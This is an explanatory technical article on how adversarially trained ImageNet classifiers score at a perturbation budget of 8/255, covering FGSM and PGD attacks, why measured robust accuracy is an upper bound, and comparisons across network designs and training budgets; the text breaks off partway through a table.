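# Robust accuracy of adversarially trained ImageNet models at epsilon 8/255, and how the attack used to test them changes it

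## What does robust accuracy at 8/255 on ImageNet measure?

An image classifier assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. Its adversarial robustness is how well its answers hold up against small changes chosen to cause mistakes. Researchers usually measure it by limiting how far an attacker may change each pixel, attacking every image in a test set within that limit, and counting the images that the classifier still gets right. For ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, one such limit is 8/255, meaning 8 steps on the 0 to 255 scale on which computers store pixel values. Published results at that limit range from below 20% to above 50%. Much of this spread arises because the quantity that a test can compute differs from the one that "robust accuracy" refers to.

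### The images and the attacker's budget

These tests use ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 classes. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives its size as 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. The organisers did not release the labels of a further test set, so researchers normally test on the validation images. Some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. Most classifiers take in a 224 by 224 pixel version of the photograph, with a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, or 150,528 numbers per image. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly.

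An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model get it wrong. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an early demonstration on ImageNet, in which a perturbation about the size of the smallest step an 8-bit image can record changed the answer of GoogLeNet, a leading classifier at the time.

The perturbation budget, epsilon (ε), is the most by which the attacker may change any pixel value. At 8/255, a value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A value of 3 may go only from 0 to 11, since nothing lies below 0. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, write the rule as a clipping formula, which they apply to each colour value $X$ of the original image and the proposed new value $X'$:

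$$\min\{255,\; X+\epsilon,\; \max\{0,\; X-\epsilon,\; X'\}\}$$

The 8/255 limit is called an L-infinity budget because the L-infinity norm of a perturbation is the size of its largest change to any single value. The attacker may change all 150,528 values at once, each by up to 8/255 in whichever direction does the most harm.

The budget is meant to be small enough that the correct label stays the same. Kurakin and colleagues kept to budgets of 16/255 or less in their later experiments because people perceive such changes as slight noise, if at all. But *Instance adaptive adversarial training* (Balaji, Goldstein and Hoffman, 2019) shows a bird from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in ten classes, that turns into a passable deer within a budget of 8/255. Requiring the answer "bird" across that whole budget means requiring a wrong answer for some versions of the image. Some ImageNet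 photographs probably have the same problem, though it is unclear how many, and even an ideal classifier would lose points on them.

Real attackers also don't have to keep to a per-pixel limit. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly. They defend them as a well-defined exercise, arguing that a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too, though success doesn't guarantee robustness in those conditions.

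### Training with one budget for every image

Ordinary training adjusts the parameters of a network, θ, to make its average loss small. The loss $L$ is a number that grows as the network gives less probability to the correct class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attacker inside the objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

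Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct class and δ the perturbation. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed δ that raises the loss most for each image. The trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing the parameters that give the lowest average loss on these perturbed images.

The trainer attacks each batch of images using the current model, then updates the parameters on the attacked images as if they were ordinary data. Each batch needs a new attack because the previous update changed the model. Danskin's theorem says that, for smooth functions, an update computed at the exact inner maximum reduces the full objective. Real networks are not smooth in the required sense, and the attack only approximates the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge both gaps and rely on their observation that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during this training.

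In *uniform adversarial training*, "uniform" means that the formula uses the same ε for every training image. The word follows Balaji and colleagues, who use the phrase "uniform perturbation radius" to distinguish the standard method from their own, which gives each image a separate ε.

Robust accuracy at 8/255 measures resistance to changes chosen by an attacker, not to random noise, and training on random noise does not provide the same resistance. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such training on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An undefended network got 89.4% of attacked images wrong. Networks trained with random noise did about as badly, getting 90.4% wrong when the noise changed each pixel by a random amount within the attack's limit, and 86.2% wrong when it moved each pixel up or down at random by the full limit. A network trained on attacked images got 17.9% wrong. Goodfellow and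 colleagues attribute the difference to random changes across many pixels mostly canceling out inside the network, whereas an attacker chooses changes that add up.

### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues produced those attacked images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one formula:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

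The gradient $\nabla_x L$ holds one number for each of the image's values, giving the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that value went up slightly. FGSM throws away the rates and keeps the signs. Every value then moves by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss, so that 120 becomes 128 or 112. (The loss stands in for what the attacker really wants, an error. Whether an answer is right or wrong changes in a jump, so it offers no slope to follow, and attacks climb a smooth *surrogate loss* in its place.)

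For a linear model with two classes this single step is the worst perturbation there is. A deep network bends. The gradient at the original photograph describes the loss close to that photograph, and by the time every value has moved 8 steps the best direction may be a different one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking smaller steps and computing the gradient again after each:

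$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is α, and $\Pi_{\epsilon}$ is the projection, which brings any value that has strayed outside the budget back to its edge. PGD-k means PGD with k steps. (The attack in fact climbs the loss. "Descent" is an inherited name.)

In the example of the pixel value of 120, with a budget of 8 and a step size of 2, PGD might start at 125, since it usually begins at a random point inside the budget. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss and works backwards to get the gradient. If the gradient for this value is positive, 125 becomes 127, while each of the other 150,527 values moves up or down by 2 according to the sign of its own gradient. The projection doesn't change 127, which is within the allowed range of 112 to 128. The attacker then computes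 the gradient for the new image. If the sign is still positive, the value goes to 129 and the projection cuts it back to 128. If the sign has flipped because the other values have moved too, the value returns to 125.

The tester has to choose the step size and the number of steps together. An attack with too few small steps ends before it has used its full budget, and one with steps that are too large keeps jumping over the points where the loss is highest. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 models at a budget of 8 with 7 steps of size 2, which can move a pixel value 14 units across its 16-unit allowed range. Their hardest test used 20 steps of the same size. Kurakin and colleagues changed each pixel value by 1 per step, and their rule for the number of steps gives 10 at this budget.

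The tester also chooses the number of restarts. Each restart repeats the whole attack from a new random starting point, and an image counts as an error if any run succeeds. On an MNIST model, Mądry and colleagues measured 93.2% accuracy against an attack with 40 steps and one starting point. The same model's accuracy fell to 91.8% with 100 steps, 90.4% with 20 starting points, and 89.3% with both.

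### Any wrong answer, or one in particular

All of these formulas describe untargeted attacks, which succeed if the model gives any wrong class. A targeted attack aims for one wrong class chosen in advance. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) gives the one-step version:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x - \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y_{\text{target}})\big)$$

The minus sign makes the attack lower the loss for the target class, which makes that class more probable. The target can be the class to which the model assigns the lowest probability or a class drawn at random (a random-target attack). The multi-step version makes the same sign change in the PGD formula.

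Kurakin and colleagues used targeted attacks on ImageNet because it has many similar classes, so untargeted attacks tend to produce uninteresting errors, such as mistaking one breed of sled dog for another. Robust accuracy still counts those errors in full. An untargeted attack on a photograph of a husky succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and the easiest one to reach is quite likely another of the 120 dog breeds. It is much harder, within the same perturbation limit, to make the model predict a class drawn at random from the 999 wrong ones, such as "teapot".

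Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, measured the smallest distortion that fools a range of classifiers. They found that targeted attacks needed only slightly more distortion than untargeted ones, and that the gap narrowed as image resolution rose. But their datasets had between 10 and 30 classes, and they measured the distortion needed, whereas an ImageNet test fixes the maximum distortion and counts the images that withstand the attack. If the distortion needed is close to that limit for many images, a small difference can still decide whether a large share of them withstand the attack.

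### A worst case that tests can only approach from above

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. For a classifier $f$ and $N$ test images,

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i \;\text{ for all }\; \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Leaving the image alone is one of the allowed perturbations, so robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

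The "for all" condition is hard to check because an image can be altered in so many ways. Even if the attacker sticks to whole-number changes, a pixel value of 120 has 17 possible settings, and an image with 150,528 such values has 17 to the power of 150,528 possible versions, a number with more than 185,000 digits. Random sampling is of little use because failures can be extremely rare and still be easy for an attacker to find. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of robust models, that computing the exact answer is NP-hard (in effect, hopeless at scale) even for networks with a single layer.

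So testers run attacks. A successful attack proves that the model isn't robust on that image, since anyone can feed the altered image to the model and check the answer. If the attack fails, the model may still misclassify the image under perturbations that weren't tried. PGD-20 from one starting point, for example, passes through only 21 versions of the image.

Robust accuracy measured with a real attack is an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy on the tested images, because another attack may break images that the first one didn't. Suppose a model classifies 600 of 1,000 unaltered images correctly and an attack breaks 200 of those. The measured robust accuracy is 40%. If a second attack breaks 50 of the remaining 400, the figure falls to 35%. Further attacks may lower it again but can't raise it. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019) warn in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based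 Adversarial Testing* that the gap between the bound and the true value may give "a false sense of security".

The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues shows how stronger attacks tighten the upper bound on robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%. At a budget of 8, it scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7, and 45.8% against PGD-20. The last figure is the most informative because it gives the lowest bound, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 45.8%. Combining attacks can lower the bound further, because an image then counts only if the model classifies it correctly under every attack. AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench uses, combines attacks in this way.

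Even after a strong attack, a different one might lower the bound further. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD, because when they ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images, the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. But they allowed that isolated points with much higher loss could exist, and many runs of one method can all miss them. Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal", since the defender has to show that no attack works, and they recommend testing with several sufficiently different attacks, adapted to the model under test.

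Other methods prove a lower bound on robust accuracy by certifying, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget can change the model's answer. Croce and colleagues leave these methods out of their benchmark because the certified figures often fall far below the true robust accuracy. The figures in the literature are therefore upper bounds of varying tightness. A weak attack can only make a figure too high, so a high figure doesn't by itself show that a model is robust.

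### The same budget on a larger image

RobustBench tests CIFAR-10 models at 8/255 and ImageNet models at 4/255, which makes 8/255 on ImageNet a severe test by the leaderboard's standard. It is also a larger perturbation than the same 8/255 on CIFAR-10, if one measures size by ordinary Euclidean length. When each of $d$ values moves by the full budget, the length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{\epsilon^2+\epsilon^2+\dots+\epsilon^2}=\epsilon\sqrt{d}$$

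With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, ε = 8/255 is about 0.0314. An ImageNet input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, so the longest perturbation has a Euclidean length of 0.0314 × √150,528, or about 12.2. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, so its longest perturbation is about 1.74. The ImageNet maximum is exactly 7 times as large because the images are 224 pixels on each side instead of 32.

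An image's length grows with the number of pixels by the same rule as the perturbation's, so the ratio between them stays the same on average, as *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) points out. The sevenfold difference in perturbation length therefore does not show that 8/255 is seven times harder to withstand on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves a more exact result for images enlarged by replacing each pixel with a $b$ by $b$ block of identical pixels. The best possible classifier for the large images withstands perturbations exactly $b$ times as long as the best one for the small images. If CIFAR-10 were enlarged to 224 by 224 in this way, a perturbation of length 12.2 would be as dangerous, in principle, as one of length 1.74 at the original size.

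Results about the best possible classifier may not apply to the ones people train. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that, in common networks before training, the damage an attacker can do with a fixed per-pixel budget grows with the square root of the number of inputs. For example, a single artificial neuron with $d$ inputs starts with weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d}$, so an attacker who changes each input by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the output shifts it by about $\epsilon \times d \times 1/\sqrt{d} = \epsilon\sqrt{d}$. In their experiments, this dependence persisted after both ordinary and adversarial training, but it weakened as they trained against stronger attacks, and the trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability eventually stopped depending on image size.

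The two experiments that separate image size from content support different explanations. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* compares CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values each, with MNIST digits enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels, which have 3,136. CIFAR-10 models were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training, and the paper attributes most of the difference to image complexity. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and found that attacks became easier as resolution rose. For one adversarially trained network on pictures of vegetable seeds, the mean squared distortion that was enough to fool it on 90% of images fell from 0.000667 at 64 by 64 pixels to 0.0000219 at 400 by 400. That is a drop in root-mean-square change from roughly 6.6 to 1.2 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale. The attacks limited the Euclidean length of the change,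 so these numbers do not carry over to an L-infinity budget, and they do not establish whether geometry or network design is the cause.

ImageNet differs from CIFAR-10 in both respects, and it also has a hundred times as many classes for a model to confuse. Any of these differences could explain why one model scores lower at 8/255 on ImageNet than another does on CIFAR-10, and the sevenfold difference in length isn't enough to determine which.

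## What accuracy do adversarially trained ImageNet models reach at 8/255 under untargeted attack?

In 2018 it looked as if nobody could train an ImageNet model to withstand untargeted attacks of about 8/255. In *Universal Adversarial Training*, Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018) studied universal perturbations, which are single patterns that change a classifier's answer on almost any photograph. On ImageNet, researchers usually allow these patterns a budget of 10/255. A model that resists every attack tailored to an individual image also resists universal patterns of the same size, so standard adversarial training at 10/255 would have been a natural defence. But they wrote that such training worked only for small datasets like CIFAR-10 and for small budgets, and that they could not do it for ImageNet at the budgets they needed. One obstacle was the computation required to generate a new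 multi-step attack for every training image. They also suspected that ImageNet is inherently easy to attack, since untargeted changes of 2/255 often badly degraded an ordinary classifier.

Researchers have since trained ImageNet models at 8/255, with partial success. Under multi-step untargeted attacks at that epsilon, most of the models described below classify between about 12% and 33% of photographs correctly. Figures near 50% come from random-target attacks. A model's place in the 12% to 33% range depends more on the network's design and the details of the training procedure than on the training budget.

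### One network trained at three budgets

The simplest comparison uses ResNet-50, a convolutional network with about 26 million parameters that many robustness papers use as their baseline. *robustness*, a software library that students in Mądry's research group (MadryLab) released in 2019, includes three ImageNet versions of it. One had ordinary training (a budget of 0), and the other two had uniform adversarial training at 4/255 and 8/255.

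MadryLab attacked each version with PGD-100. The step size was 2.5 times the test budget, divided by the number of steps. At 8/255 each step therefore moves a pixel value by 0.2 on the 0 to 255 scale, and 100 steps can move it by 20, which is more than enough to cross its 16-unit allowed range. The results were:

| Test budget | Ordinary training | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
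| None (clean accuracy) | 76.13% | 62.42% | 47.91% |
| 4/255 | 0.03% | 33.38% | 33.03% |
| 8/255 | 0.01% | 12.73% | 19.52% |
| 16/255 | 0.01% | 1.37% | 4.82% |

The same attack with 20 steps gave figures at most 0.4 percentage points higher. MadryLab's documentation doesn't give the number of test images, but a score of 0.01% requires more than 6,600, so the test probably covered all 50,000 validation images.

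Out of 1,000 photographs, the model trained at 8/255 classifies about 479 correctly without an attack and 195 under the attack at 8/255, so it keeps about 41% of its correct answers. The model trained at 4/255 classifies 624 correctly without an attack but only 127 under the same attack, so it keeps about 20%.

Training at epsilon 8/255 instead of 4/255 therefore raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by 6.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 14.5 points. The 8/255 model's clean accuracy is 28.2 points lower than with ordinary training, and it misclassifies more than half of unaltered photographs. The larger epsilon doesn't help against attacks at 4/255, where the two robust models score within half a point of each other.

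Whether this is a good trade depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose that an attacker alters a share $p$ of the photographs, using the full 8/255, and leaves the rest alone. The model trained at 8/255 gives more correct answers overall when

$$47.91(1-p)+19.52\,p \;>\; 62.42(1-p)+12.73\,p$$

which works out to $p$ greater than about 0.68. Unless attackers alter more than two thirds of the photographs, the model trained at 4/255 makes fewer mistakes in total, even though every attack in this example is at 8/255.

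MadryLab trained these models with the settings of ordinary training, such as the learning rate, without tuning them. It expected that a search for better settings would raise the robust accuracies by a few points. The 19.52% is an upper bound on this model's robust accuracy, but a better-trained ResNet-50 could score higher.

The library also includes a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its accuracy is 87.03% on clean images and 53.29% against PGD-100 at 8/255, so it keeps 61% of its clean accuracy. Adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 8.2 points, from 95.25%, compared with a drop of 28.2 points on ImageNet. At 16/255, the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy falls to 17.62%, roughly the ImageNet model's accuracy at 8/255. Since both models use the same type of network and MadryLab set the attack's step size by the same rule, most of this difference probably comes from the data,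 but the comparison doesn't show which difference between the datasets matters most.

### Better training of the same network

MadryLab's guess about tuning seems to have been right. In 2020 Hadi Salman, one of the library's developers, and several colleagues released another collection of robust ImageNet models, including a ResNet-50 trained at 4/255. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a study of how network design affects robustness, tested this model at 8/255 with PGD-100 on the full validation set. Its robust accuracy was 15.83% and its clean accuracy was 63.87%. Both are higher than for MadryLab's model of the same design and training budget, robust accuracy by 3.1 points and clean accuracy slightly.

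Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, compared a ResNet-50 from each collection on the same 1,000 images. At a test budget of 4/255, Salman's model scored 36.9% under AutoAttack and the library's scored 30.9%. The library's model had a clean accuracy of 63.4%, so it was presumably the one trained at 4/255. With only 1,000 images, each figure could easily be off by two or three points, but Salman's model again scored higher.

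*Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) lists a ResNet-50 from earlier work, apparently Salman's, that was trained from scratch at 8/255. It has a clean accuracy of 54.9% and an accuracy of 19.7% under AutoAttack at 8/255, on the 5,000 validation images that RobustBench uses. The robust accuracy is close to MadryLab's 19.52%, but this model's clean accuracy is seven points higher and its test was harder, since AutoAttack usually finds errors that PGD-100 misses.

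If both models are Salman's, they also give a second estimate of the effect of a larger training budget. Training at 8/255 instead of 4/255 raised robust accuracy at 8/255 by 3.9 points, from 15.83% to 19.7%, and lowered clean accuracy by 9 points. The true gain is probably larger than 3.9 points, because the 4/255 model was tested only with PGD-100.

### Training budgets between 2.5/255 and 7.5/255

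In *RobArch*, Peng and colleagues varied the training budget in smaller steps. They trained ResNet-50 three times with Fast-AT, a cheap form of adversarial training that attacks each training image with a single FGSM step and needs only 15 passes through the data. Fast-AT can train a ResNet-50 in under 13 hours. They then tested the models with PGD-10 on the full validation set:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Tested at 2/255 | Tested at 4/255 | Tested at 8/255 |
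|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5/255 | 60.04% | 43.06% | 25.34% | 6.49% |
| 5/255 | 56.09% | 42.66% | 30.43% | 12.61% |
| 7.5/255 | 49.80% | 36.86% | 26.95% | 13.87% |

Going from 2.5/255 to 5/255 nearly doubles accuracy at 8/255 and lowers clean accuracy by 4 points. Going further to 7.5/255 adds only 1.3 points at 8/255, while lowering clean accuracy by another 6.3 points and reducing accuracy at 4/255. Peng and colleagues used 5/255 for the rest of their single-step experiments because it gave a reasonable balance across all the tests.

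They didn't try budgets above 7.5/255. The developers of Fast-AT had found that training at more than 10/255 ends in catastrophic overfitting, in which a model learns to resist the one-step attack it trains on but loses its resistance to attacks with more steps. Some of Peng and colleagues' networks failed this way even at 5/255. One version of ResNet-50 with a smaller first filter had 59.59% clean accuracy and 0.04% accuracy against PGD-10 at 8/255.

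The small gain from 5/255 to 7.5/255 may therefore reflect single-step training more than ImageNet itself. Salman's ResNet-50, trained at 4/255 with three attack steps per image, scores 15.83% at 8/255, higher than all three single-step models, even though it was tested with 100 attack steps and they were tested with 10. MadryLab's larger jump from 12.73% to 19.52% also suggests that a larger training epsilon can still raise accuracy substantially when the training method can make use of it.

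A model can also be trained at a larger budget than the one used to test it. Liu and colleagues compared two versions of ResNet-152, a deeper network of the same family. The first was trained at 4/255. The second was trained at 16/255 and had extra layers meant to remove noise from the network's internal features. At a test budget of 4/255, the first scored 46.7% under AutoAttack and the second 41.0%. At 8/255 the second scored higher, so rankings at 4/255 don't always hold at 8/255, though the extra layers make this an imperfect comparison of training budgets.

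Liu and colleagues found the reversal because they measured accuracy across a range of budgets. For each image, they ran a binary search for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds. The accuracy at 8/255, or at any other budget, is the share of images whose smallest successful budget is larger than that. They argue that earlier disagreements over which type of network is more robust arose partly because different benchmarks had each tested at a different single budget.

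### Redesigned networks with half the training budget

Changing the network can do more for accuracy at 8/255 than doubling the training budget. Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, tested three standard convolutional networks and a redesigned version of each with PGD-100 on all 50,000 validation images:

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
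| ResNet-50 | 26 million | 63.87% | 15.83% |
| Redesigned ResNet-50 | 26 million | 70.17% | 21.77% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 million | 67.06% | 18.31% |
| Redesigned ResNet-101 | 46 million | 71.88% | 23.01% |
| WideResNet-101-2 | 127 million | 69.30% | 19.95% |
| Redesigned WideResNet-101-2 | 104 million | 73.44% | 25.31% |

These models were almost certainly trained at 4/255, so the table shows their accuracy under attacks twice as large as those used in training. The first row is Salman's ResNet-50 again. The three redesigned networks have the same clean and robust accuracy, to two decimal places, as the three main models in *RobArch*, and Singh and colleagues list the smallest and largest of those as trained at 4/255. The standard ResNet-101 and WideResNet-101-2 were presumably trained at 4/255 too, since Peng and colleagues present all six models as products of one training method.

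The redesign consists of four changes. The first makes the network deeper and narrower, with most of its layers in the middle stages and very few in the last. The second changes the input stage so that it shrinks the image less abruptly. The third adds squeeze-and-excitation blocks, which strengthen or weaken each feature channel according to the content of the whole image. The fourth replaces the ReLU activation function, which has a sharp corner at zero, with a smooth one called SiLU. Earlier work had suggested that smooth activation functions give more useful gradients during adversarial training.

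Peng and colleagues added the changes to ResNet-50 one after another, using single-step training and testing with PGD-10. Accuracy at 8/255 rose from 12.62% to 15.27% with the new depths and widths, to 15.85% with the new input stage, to 16.43% with squeeze-and-excitation and to 18.97% with SiLU. They trained each version three times and tested each trained model three times. The standard deviations at 8/255 were all below 0.3 points, so most of these gains are much larger than the variation between runs.

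The gains may be somewhat overstated. In *RobArch*, the same group trained more than 150 models and chose designs by their scores on the same validation images used for the final figures. Selecting from that many candidates will favour some that happen to suit those images, but this seems unlikely to explain differences of 5 or 6 points on a set of 50,000.

Making a standard network bigger helps much less. With single-step training, ResNet-101 scores 15.93% against PGD-10 at 8/255, ResNet-152 scores 15.87% and WideResNet-101-2 scores 16.14%, although WideResNet-101-2 has almost three times as many parameters as ResNet-101. The redesigned ResNet-50 reaches 18.97% with about a fifth of the parameters of WideResNet-101-2. Making the redesigned network bigger does seem to help, since the versions with 46 and 104 million parameters score 20.98% and 22.50%.

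The largest redesigned network scores 25.31% in the PGD-100 test, compared with 19.52% for MadryLab's ResNet-50, which was trained at the full 8/255. The redesigned network leads because its clean accuracy is 25.5 points higher, even though a smaller share of its correct answers stays correct under attack (about 34%, compared with 41%).

### Models trained or fine-tuned at 8/255

The highest accuracies at 8/255 come from newer networks trained at that epsilon. Singh and colleagues measured them with AutoAttack on the 5,000 RobustBench images.

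Several of these networks are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and repeatedly mix information between parts of it. ViT is the original design and XCiT is a later variant. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network that borrows features from transformers. In models labelled "ConvStem", Singh and colleagues replaced the first step, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a few layers of overlapping filters.

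| Network | Parameters | Training at 8/255 | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25 million | from scratch | 54.9% | 19.7% |
| XCiT-S | 26 million | from scratch | 63.5% | 25.0% |
| ViT-S + ConvStem | 23 million | fine-tuned | 67.5% | 28.2% |
| XCiT-L | 104 million | from scratch | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T + ConvStem | 29 million | fine-tuned | 68.6% | 29.6% |
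| ConvNeXt-B + ConvStem | 89 million | fine-tuned | 71.7% | 33.2% |

The models trained from scratch came from earlier papers. Singh and colleagues made their own three by taking models already fully adversarially trained at 4/255 and training them for another 25 epochs at 8/255. They reasoned that such models already have some resistance at 8/255 and need only small changes to adapt. The XCiT models, by comparison, were trained for 110 epochs at 8/255.

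ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem has 10 points more robust accuracy and nearly 14 points more clean accuracy than ResNet-50, which is similar in size. Its lead over XCiT-L, which has more than three times as many parameters, is only about 45 images out of 5,000, so the two are best regarded as equally robust. The best model, ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem, still correctly classifies under attack about 46% of the images it gets right without one. That is a larger share than for MadryLab's ResNet-50, even though ConvNeXt-B was tested with the harder attack.

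The training procedure accounts for much of this improvement. Singh and colleagues measured the effect of each change at 4/255 for ConvNeXt-T with a ConvStem. Basic adversarial training from random parameters gave 37.6% under AutoAttack. Starting from a network that had already had ordinary training raised this to 42.2%. Adding heavy data augmentation, which distorts, erases and blends the training photographs, raised it to 47.5%, and then extending the training from 50 to 300 epochs raised it to 49.5%. With heavy augmentation, training a ConvNeXt from random parameters failed, whereas a network that already classifies photographs well gets through the early stages of adversarial training more easily.

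Peng and colleagues trained a plain ConvNeXt-T with Fast-AT, and it reached only 21.35% clean accuracy and 4.07% against PGD-10 at 8/255. They blamed a mismatch between Fast-AT and the optimizers, learning rates and augmentation that newer networks normally use. With a ConvStem and the longer procedure, almost the same network reaches 29.6% robust accuracy under a stronger attack. A low score for a type of network may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found the right way to train it.

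Singh and colleagues also tested a ConvNeXt-B with a ConvStem that had trained only at 4/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack fell steadily as the test budget grew:

| Test budget | None | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

The fine-tuned model of the same design scores 33.2% at 8/255. Fine-tuning at the larger budget raised robust accuracy by only about 2.8 points, so most of the model's robustness at 8/255 came from its earlier training, which used no images attacked at 8/255. Fine-tuning also lowered clean accuracy by about 4.2 points. By the earlier calculation, it reduces total mistakes only if attackers alter more than 60% of the photographs.

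These newer models also lose less clean accuracy. Liu and colleagues report 83.8% clean accuracy for a ConvNeXt-B with ordinary training. The fine-tuned model's 71.7% is about 12 points lower, whereas MadryLab's ResNet-50 lost 28 points. The two ConvNeXt figures come from slightly different networks and different sets of validation images, but neither difference is likely to change the comparison much.

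Whether these results refute the pessimism of 2018 depends on what counts as a robust model. Training at 8/255 is clearly possible, but an attacker can still make the best of these models fail on two thirds of photographs. The third it gets right is far more than the 0.01% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

### Results for the largest models at 4/255

Most of the best-known robust ImageNet models have their headline results at 4/255, the budget RobustBench uses. Singh and colleagues call 4/255 the standard for the dataset but note that larger perturbations might still be imperceptible. The same model scores much higher at 4/255 than at 8/255, so comparing scores across the two budgets can be misleading.

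*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust models give up, reports that the leaderboard's ImageNet track lists 30 models published between 2019 and 2024. Their robust accuracy at 4/255 averages 46.69% and ranges from about 26% to about 64%, while their clean accuracy averages 73.12%. On the CIFAR-10 track, the most robust model scores 75.28% at 8/255, more than twice the 33.2% that the fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B scores on ImageNet under the same kind of attack and budget.

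Liu and colleagues trained some of the stronger models at 4/255. Their best, a large vision transformer called Swin-L that mixes information within small windows of the image, reached 79.7% clean accuracy and 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Their largest ConvNeXt reached 78.8% and 60.1%. Both AutoAttack scores come from 1,000 randomly chosen validation images, so they aren't strictly comparable with RobustBench scores. XCiT-L scored 49.6% on those images and 47.6% on the RobustBench set.

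The highest figure at 4/255 comes from a much larger training effort. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues introduced a method called AdvXL and used it to train a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. To limit computation, they did most of the training on 112 by 112 pixel images with one attack step each, then finished with a much shorter period at 224 by 224 pixels and three steps. Web images have captions rather than ImageNet labels, so the model learned to match each attacked image to its caption, using an existing text encoder to turn the captions into numbers it could compare with the image.

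This model scored 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255 on the 5,000 RobustBench images, 11.4 points above the previous record. That score is also well above the top of the range Bunzel gives for the leaderboard, which suggests that the model was not among the 30 entries.

A score at 4/255 can't be reliably converted into one at 8/255. When the test budget doubles from 4/255 to 8/255, MadryLab's ResNet-50 trained at 4/255 keeps 38% of its robust accuracy under PGD-100, and Salman's keeps 41%. The largest redesigned network of Peng and colleagues keeps 50%, falling from 51.03% to 25.31%. Singh and colleagues' ConvNeXt-B keeps 54% under AutoAttack. Applied to the AdvXL model's 71.0%, these ratios give 27% to 38% at 8/255. The upper end seems more likely because the ratio is higher for the more robust models, but none of the four was close to the AdvXL model in size or training data.

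## Why do some papers report about 50% at the same budget?

Balaji and colleagues report that a ResNet-50 with uniform adversarial training classifies 49.11% of ImageNet photographs correctly under attack at 8/255. MadryLab reports 19.52% for the same type of network. Balaji's attack pushed each photograph towards a single wrong class drawn at random, and the model had trained on attacks of the same kind at 16/255. A shortage of attack steps doesn't explain the higher figure, since Balaji's attack took 1,000 steps and MadryLab's took 100.

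### Training at 16/255 and testing with random targets

The experiment covers three ResNets of different depths. Every training image had a budget of 16/255, and the training attack was PGD-30 with steps of 1/255 towards a random target. Balaji and colleagues then tested the models with random-target PGD-1000 at four budgets:

| Network | Clean accuracy | 4/255 | 8/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
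| ResNet-50 | 50.99% | 50.89% | 49.11% | 44.71% | 35.82% |
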